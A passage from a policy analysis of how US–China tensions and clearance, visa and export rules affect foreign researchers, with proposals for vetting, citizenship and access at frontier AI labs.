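Three studies compared the work of scientists exposed to US–China tensions with that of similar scientists who were less exposed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began conducting in 2018. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed grants and publications across science and engineering. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used researchers' names to identify those of Chinese descent.

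| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published only with other foreigners | About 2% fewer medical papers and 10% fewer citations to them |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 92% still publishing at the end of 2021, against 95% |
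| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 US-based researchers with Chinese names | 228,139 other US-based researchers | 8–11% lower output and a 10% higher rate of stopping publication |

The effects reached far more people than those investigated. Disclosed NIH investigations involved 214 scientists, but Jia and colleagues found declines at most of the institutions they studied, including those with no publicly known case. Some of the 12 scientists they interviewed no longer started projects with Chinese colleagues because a reporting mistake might bring an investigation, and as a result they also lost access to equipment, students and postdocs. Flynn and colleagues found a drop of about 5% in papers even among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in the United States.

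The initiative cannot explain all of this, because Flynn and colleagues found declines starting in 2016, two years before it began. They attribute much of the change to perceived hostility rather than to any particular policy. After 2016, students of Chinese descent became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and many chose other English-speaking countries instead. The drop was steepest among graduates of top-ranked universities, who had the most alternatives.

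Some scientists changed subject to protect themselves. Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose case prosecutors dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that such moves reduced the loss of funding for senior scientists and for people in less sensitive fields. The moves did not significantly protect scientists of Asian descent or junior researchers, and in sensitive fields they were associated with even larger losses.

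Publication records don't reliably show what happened in AI. A computer scientist who stops publishing may have left the country, changed careers or joined an American company that keeps its research secret. Li and colleagues found that people with Chinese collaborators were especially likely to stop publishing in fields including engineering and computing. Some of them may have joined the companies that now run frontier labs.

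*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) identified 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had started after 2018. This shows that universities kept recruiting, but it doesn't show how many professors they retained, because a list of current professors omits everyone who has left. Recent arrivals would make up a large share of the list even if many senior people had gone.

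Departures have continued since the initiative ended. In 2025 CNN counted at least 85 scientists who had moved full-time from the United States to Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*). Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) attributed the trend to American hostility and larger Chinese research budgets.

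### Limits on skilled visas

When visa limits prevent a large company from employing people in the United States, it can employ them abroad instead. The annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. In *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (NBER, 2020), the economist Britta Glennon linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign offices. She found that after the cap fell, employment at foreign affiliates rose 27 percent more for companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers than for companies that did not.

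Glennon (2020) found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* that companies hired about 40 people abroad for every 100 visa rejections, and that the most international companies hired about 90. The people hired abroad were not necessarily those who had been rejected, and their jobs may have been different, but the visa cap evidently moved a good deal of skilled work out of the country.

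A frontier lab with an office in London could also respond to visa limits by moving commercial research there. This would be easier for the lab than for a start-up. Glennon told the Senate that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants. Moving work abroad would not get around the clearance and export rules, so Glennon's estimate applies to the researcher from Hyderabad if she loses her visa, but not if she only lacks a clearance.

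### The space industry under the ITAR

American rocket companies have long worked under the ITAR, which require a license before a foreign person can see technical data about rockets. Congress put commercial satellites under the same rules in 1999, and the government moved most of them to the looser EAR in 2014. Many companies avoid the licensing work by hiring only US persons.

The U.S. space industry grew despite ITAR restrictions. In 2008, the Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* called America's space economy the largest and most technologically advanced in the world. By 2024, SpaceX alone was conducting about half of the world's orbital launches.

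Most of the measured costs concern sales rather than staff. In a 2007 government survey, space companies said licensing problems cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. This was about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports from the same survey that compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year and burdened small companies most. The companies supplied these figures and had a reason to want looser rules.

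The effect on hiring is less clear, because the engineers whom companies never interviewed are much harder to count than the contracts they lost. The Potomac Institute concluded that the ITAR keep the country from using a trained global workforce, and Aerospace America made a similar complaint about foreign graduates of American universities.

A large domestic labor pool probably explains much of the rocket industry's success in hiring. Rocket companies need many engineers with bachelor's degrees, and students on temporary visas earn only about a tenth of American bachelor's degrees in engineering, so a company that rejects all of them can still hire from about 90% of new graduates. Frontier labs do much of their research hiring at the doctoral level. Xie and colleagues calculate that people on temporary visas earned 46% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020, so a lab with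 the same policy would lose almost half of its candidates at that level.

The labor pool is only part of the explanation. Space companies could also hire permanent residents without a license. NASA and the Pentagon bought most of their launches from American companies, which protected those companies from foreign competitors that could hire more freely. Frontier labs have government customers too, but most of their revenue comes from businesses and consumers who can switch to a better foreign model.

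### What carries over to a frontier lab

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that fear spreads well beyond the people a rule covers, because this happened in several fields and does not depend on how universities pay for research. A naturalized researcher who can lawfully apply for a clearance may choose not to, to avoid questions about an uncle in China, in the same way that many professors wanted to stop applying for grants.

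In the hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, 40 were citizens, 75% of those citizens were willing to apply for a clearance, and the government approved 85% of applications. Suppose 15 of the 40 were naturalized citizens from China, and 45% of the people in this group who would otherwise have applied decided not to, the same share as among the grant recipients in the survey. The lab would have about five fewer applicants, and its expected number of cleared researchers would fall from 25.5 to about 21. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the survey probably exaggerated people's reluctance.

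People with good alternatives should again react most strongly, and leading AI researchers have better alternatives than almost anyone. But many of those alternatives are at other American labs. A professor who wanted to avoid federal grants had few places to go within American science, because the government funds so much of it. A lab researcher worried about defense work can move to a nearby rival for similar pay. Fewer researchers may therefore leave the country than earlier cases suggest, and more may change employers.

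The estimates of lost output apply much less well to AI labs. Professors lost grants, Chinese co-authors and students, while a frontier lab pays for its own research and does much of it in-house. Workers in the private sector may even respond in the opposite way. Flynn and colleagues cite research by Sim and Hong (2025), who found that skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies worked harder as tensions rose. Some may have feared for their jobs, so their extra effort doesn't necessarily mean they were content to stay.

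Averages from large groups are also a poor guide to what would happen at any one lab. By the end of 2021, the scientists with Chinese collaborators in Li and colleagues' study were 3 percentage points less likely to be publishing than the comparison group. If each of the hypothetical lab's 35 visa holders had an extra 3% chance of leaving, the lab would expect to lose about one more person, with a 34% chance of losing nobody extra. For a small team, who that person is could matter more than the average. American physics could replace most of the people it lost in the 1950s, but Qian was much harder to replace.

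## Proposals to extend, grade or replace citizenship requirements

Officials, researchers and companies have suggested changes ranging from barring foreign staff from access to frontier models to giving more of them citizenship. None is yet a general requirement for AI labs.

### A bar on foreign employees

Before the June 2026 executive order on AI, Trump administration officials reportedly floated the strictest proposal, which would have barred foreign employees from using frontier models. They never published a text, so it is unclear whether "foreign" would have included permanent residents or which models would have counted as frontier.

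The Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic had much the same effect on the company's foreign staff. The department lifted the directive for two specific models, so it could still send a similar letter about another lab's next model.

A general bar could exclude a large part of the research staff at some labs. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's director of national security partnerships, told a conference that roughly half of its research team "aren't U.S. persons", ClearanceJobs reported. This is the most direct public figure for a frontier lab. If Mulligan used the term in its export-control sense, the bar would deny about half of OpenAI's researchers access to its newest models. If she meant non-citizens, a bar limited to foreign persons would affect fewer researchers, because some non-citizens have green cards.

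People who cannot use a model cannot test it. In the earlier example, ten safety researchers together had a 65% chance of finding a serious flaw. If the bar excluded five of them, the chance would fall to 41%.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counted 18 days of worldwide shutdown under the June directive. A bar that applied only to employees should not cause another shutdown, because a lab can check its employees' immigration status much more easily than its users'.

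The bar would be simple to apply and would stop models from giving controlled information to the foreign staff it covered. But Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that shutting out foreign talent would push the best researchers toward foreign competitors. China recruits through programs such as Qiming and has also pursued leading researchers with no ties to China, so a French or Indian researcher who lost access at a US lab might also get a Chinese offer.

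### Clearances for research leaders

The government could instead require clearances only for the people who direct the development of a lab's best models. They know which methods work and what the lab plans to do next, so a foreign intelligence service would gain more from recruiting one of them than from recruiting most other employees.

In August 2025, 60 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined forecast of 40% that the US government would mandate security clearance before 2028 for the leaders of research and development on the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic (*Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees*, 2025). The middle half of their answers ran from 24% to 55%.

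If the risk in that forecast had been spread evenly over the period, 16 months without a mandate would have reduced it to about 20%. Events since the forecast, including the June directive, may have raised it again. A rule that covered only cryptographers would probably not count, since few of them lead the development of a lab's main models.

Congress or the president would have to create the requirement and define a research leader. A vetting agency such as DCSA would then decide whether to clear each person. Suppose the hypothetical lab's 20 teams each have one leader, and the leaders have the same mix of legal statuses as the rest of the staff. Twelve leaders would be non-citizens, and about one of the eight citizens would fail at the assumed approval rate. The lab would then need new leaders for 13 teams. The real number might be lower because senior researchers are more likely to have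 become citizens. Those who passed could wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

The requirement would also give officials a veto over who runs research at a private company. Courts rarely review the reasons for withdrawing a clearance, so a lab could lose its chief scientist during a dispute with the Pentagon and have little chance of proving that the dispute was the cause. A company can avoid this risk today by refusing defense contracts, but that would no longer work if the requirement applied to every frontier lab.

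### Clearances for cryptography

A newer proposal would apply to one subject, cryptography, which is the mathematics behind the encryption that protects bank transfers, private messages and government files. The National Security Agency (NSA) is considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, according to a Reuters report of December 6, 2026, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is also considering limiting customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption and requiring labs to show it any significant code-breaking result first.

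The labs' own progress prompted this. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

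Reuters' two sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's pause began in October, and Google's research had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the news came out in stages. The Information reported that OpenAI was holding back such work, The New York Times then reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters added Google.

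In ordinary contract work, the government owns the secret and shares it with people it trusts. An engineer can turn down the project and keep improving the commercial model. Under the NSA's proposal, the secret could be something a lab's own researchers or model discovered. A cryptographer without a clearance might have to stop working in part of her field, even if she never wanted to work for the government.

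One of Reuters' sources said officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it. Something similar happened in 1987, when the US patent office, at the Army's request, put a secrecy order on an application by three Israeli cryptographers. They had already discussed their method with colleagues abroad, and the office soon withdrew the order.

The legal basis for a clearance requirement is uncertain. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. President Obama's order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and that ordinarily excludes a private lab's theorem. No law makes mathematics secret from the moment someone produces it, as one does for nuclear weapons designs. A lab currently cannot request a clearance without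 a classified contract, so the government would have to create another route for people doing private research.

Labs would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve important research for Americans. Americans without clearances would also have to wait, for more than six months on average. One of Reuters' sources said that, by some estimates, China's AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and some researchers were frustrated that work had stopped just as attention turned to weaknesses in older encryption.

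Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The US government's attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s supports his view. MIT Press published the source code of one program as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and officials eventually relaxed most of the controls.

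However, even a temporary restriction might be enough for the NSA if it gave banks and software companies time to replace vulnerable encryption. But replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and it would be harder to know what to replace first if American labs stopped looking for weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and supported the government's authority over such work, but he did not say that clearances were the right way to use that authority.

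Reviewing important results before publication would do less harm to foreign staff. In the early 1980s, academics voluntarily sent the NSA their cryptography papers before publishing them. Under a similar system, a foreign researcher could finish her work, and the government would learn of a dangerous result before it was published. The system would not protect her work from theft before she reported it, so a lab would still need to limit access to her files.

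### Vetting based on access

Graded vetting would cover employees of every nationality and be strictest for those who could do the most damage. Under Khawam and Schnabel's three levels of checks, described earlier, foreign citizenship would not by itself exclude anyone, although some employees would still need export licenses.

The lab would make most decisions and pay for most of the work. As an invented example, suppose it has 2,000 employees, with 1,500 in the lowest group, 400 in the middle and 100 at the top. If their checks take one, ten and 80 hours per person, the total is 13,500 hours, or a year's work for about seven and a half investigators. Giving everyone the strictest check would take 160,000 hours, or a year's work for about 89 investigators. Grading the checks would save a lot of time under most reasonable assumptions because few employees need the most dangerous kinds of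 access.

Grading would also reduce false accusations. If an in-depth review wrongly flags 5% of honest people, reviewing the 500 employees in the top two groups would produce about 25 mistakes, compared with about 100 if the lab reviewed everyone. Even 25 may be too many if they include a team's best member. People with relatives in China would probably be wrongly flagged disproportionately often.

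#### Help from the government

The government has information about foreign intelligence services that labs cannot get on their own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships could include help with vetting staff, as well as sharing threat intelligence, joint attempts to break into systems and better protection for data centers. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, and its 120-day deadline for the partnerships fell on October 3.

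The memorandum sets no standard for deciding who passes, and it does not require agencies to publish which companies take part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so an engineer taken off a project on the NSA's advice could not use it to demand the reasons. The agencies would also need money and investigators for the work, and DCSA's ordinary backlog has started to grow again.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the partnerships as voluntary. But the law firm asks whether Pentagon suppliers will feel obliged to join another of the memorandum's programs, a reserve of outside AI experts who would help the government when needed. Companies could feel the same pressure to accept vetting help. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against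 its policies, so a lab with large defense contracts may be reluctant to refuse.

Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff, so that labs do not have to work out the rules from letters to individual companies. They also suggest that Congress override California's law on background reports for a defined set of sensitive jobs. To protect innocent people, Congress could then require an independent official to review any evidence the employee is not allowed to see.

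#### Security Level 5

The Security Level 5 Task Force proposes graded vetting, monitoring and access controls in its standard for AI security, according to Just Security. An earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined Security Level 5 as the highest of several levels, meant to protect AI systems against even the most capable governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach that level, which would cover staff, hardware, software, facilities and the support they need.

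This approach does not depend on vetting alone. If a background check misses a thief, the hardware may still prevent him from copying the weights. The protection would slow a lab's work, since researchers might need approval for things they now do freely. A lab would be reluctant to accept such delays if its competitors did not, which is an argument for a national program.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Applying that principle to vetting could move the final decision about an employee from the lab to the government. A lab could then no longer save money by lowering its standards. But if officials made the decision under the existing clearance guidelines, they would have to resolve doubts against the employee,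 and a graded system could become almost as restrictive as a citizenship rule.

### Faster citizenship

The government could also keep the clearance rules and help trusted foreign researchers become citizens. This would suit labs with defense work, because those researchers could then apply for ordinary clearances.

If Congress cut the usual five-year wait between a green card and citizenship to one year for key AI researchers, an Indian researcher would become eligible for citizenship after about 12 years instead of 16, and a Chinese researcher after about five instead of nine, given the waits described at the start. Most of that time would still be spent waiting for the green card, so to help the researcher from Hyderabad soon, Congress would also have to move her forward in the green card queue.

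A green card would be enough to solve the export-control problem, even for weapons-related tests, as long as they involved nothing classified. Faster green cards would therefore help most of a lab's foreign staff, while faster citizenship would mainly help the few the lab wanted to put on classified projects.

American law already has small exceptions for both permanent residence and citizenship. The director of the CIA, the attorney general and immigration officials can together grant permanent residence to up to 100 people a year, including relatives, for national security reasons. Another provision allows up to five people a year to naturalize after as little as one year of residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. Congress could raise these limits or create a similar route for AI researchers. Officials would have to decide which researchers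 were important enough, probably with advice from labs, which would have an interest in keeping their own employees.

Between 2009 and 2016, the US military recruited more than 10,000 immigrants with medical or language skills and offered them quick naturalization. The Pentagon then tightened its background checks, and many recruits waited years for a decision. A fast route to citizenship for AI researchers could stall in the same way if agencies had too few investigators.

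Such a program would cost the government little, but it might seem unfair to nurses and engineers who had waited longer in the same queue. It would also do little to protect a researcher's relatives abroad from pressure.

The politics are uncertain. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the White House to attract "superstar AI talent" and secure AI data centers. But David Sacks, speaking as White House AI adviser, said nobody on the AI team would work on immigration, according to Lawfare. Lawfare argues that high-skilled immigration is popular with voters and needs only an official willing to champion it. More recently, Crowell & Moring wrote that the Labor Department had proposed the largest overhaul of the PERM green card process in years.

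### More limited access for non-citizens

The loosest option would let more non-citizens see particular classified information. The Limited Access Authorization already permits this, but only if no suitable U.S. citizen is readily available. The government could drop that condition for safety testing, or decide in advance that certain AI skills are rare enough to meet it.

The contracting agency would still decide case by case, and someone would have to separate the documents the person could read from the rest. That takes a lot of work for a project with thousands of mixed files, but would take less for a single report on how a model failed a biological weapons test.

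This option would mostly help people from allied countries, because officials might approve information for release to Canada but would rarely approve it for China. The researcher from Hyderabad still could not work on the project for intelligence analysts. To change that, the government would have to rewrite the limits themselves, and agencies would probably object that an allied government might recruit the person or that another country might have placed a spy there.

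### A thief with a green card and a tester on a visa

Two hypothetical employees show how differently these proposals would work. One is an ordinary engineer with a green card who copies unpublished training methods for a foreign company. The other is the Canadian biologist on the safety team, who has a work visa and an excellent record and does not want to steal anything.

| Proposal | The engineer who steals | The biologist who tests models |
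|---|---|---|
| Bar on foreign staff | No effect if the bar exempts permanent residents. Otherwise he loses the models but may still reach the files | Cannot test new models |
| Clearances for research leaders | No effect, because he leads nothing | Keeps testing but could not lead model development |
| Clearances for cryptography | No effect unless he steals cryptography research | Keeps her biological tests |
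| Graded vetting | May reveal his contacts or restrict his access | Probably keeps testing after a review |
| Faster citizenship | No protection, and he might qualify for access to more secrets | Could later apply for a clearance |
| Wider limited access | No protection | Could read some Secret results that officials approve for Canada |

Only graded vetting has a good chance of treating both correctly. It could still fail if the engineer lied about his contacts or if nobody approached him until after the review. Monitoring might then catch him copying files. If he hid a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors say Alfozan did at OpenAI, the lab would need locks and searches as well.

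The strict proposals work poorly in this case because they cover the wrong people or the wrong activity. A ban that included permanent residents might stop the engineer from taking a model's answers, but it would also stop the biologist from finding out whether those answers were dangerous. Clearances for leaders would work better if the thief were the head of research, because investigators would examine his finances and contacts before he got the job.

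The looser proposals would give the biologist more access but would not stop the engineer. A lab could combine them with graded vetting. It might review the biologist's contacts now, sponsor her for a green card, and seek limited access for her if the government had a relevant report. If she were Chinese, the State Department's policy of denial would still keep her out of some weapons tests until she received a green card.
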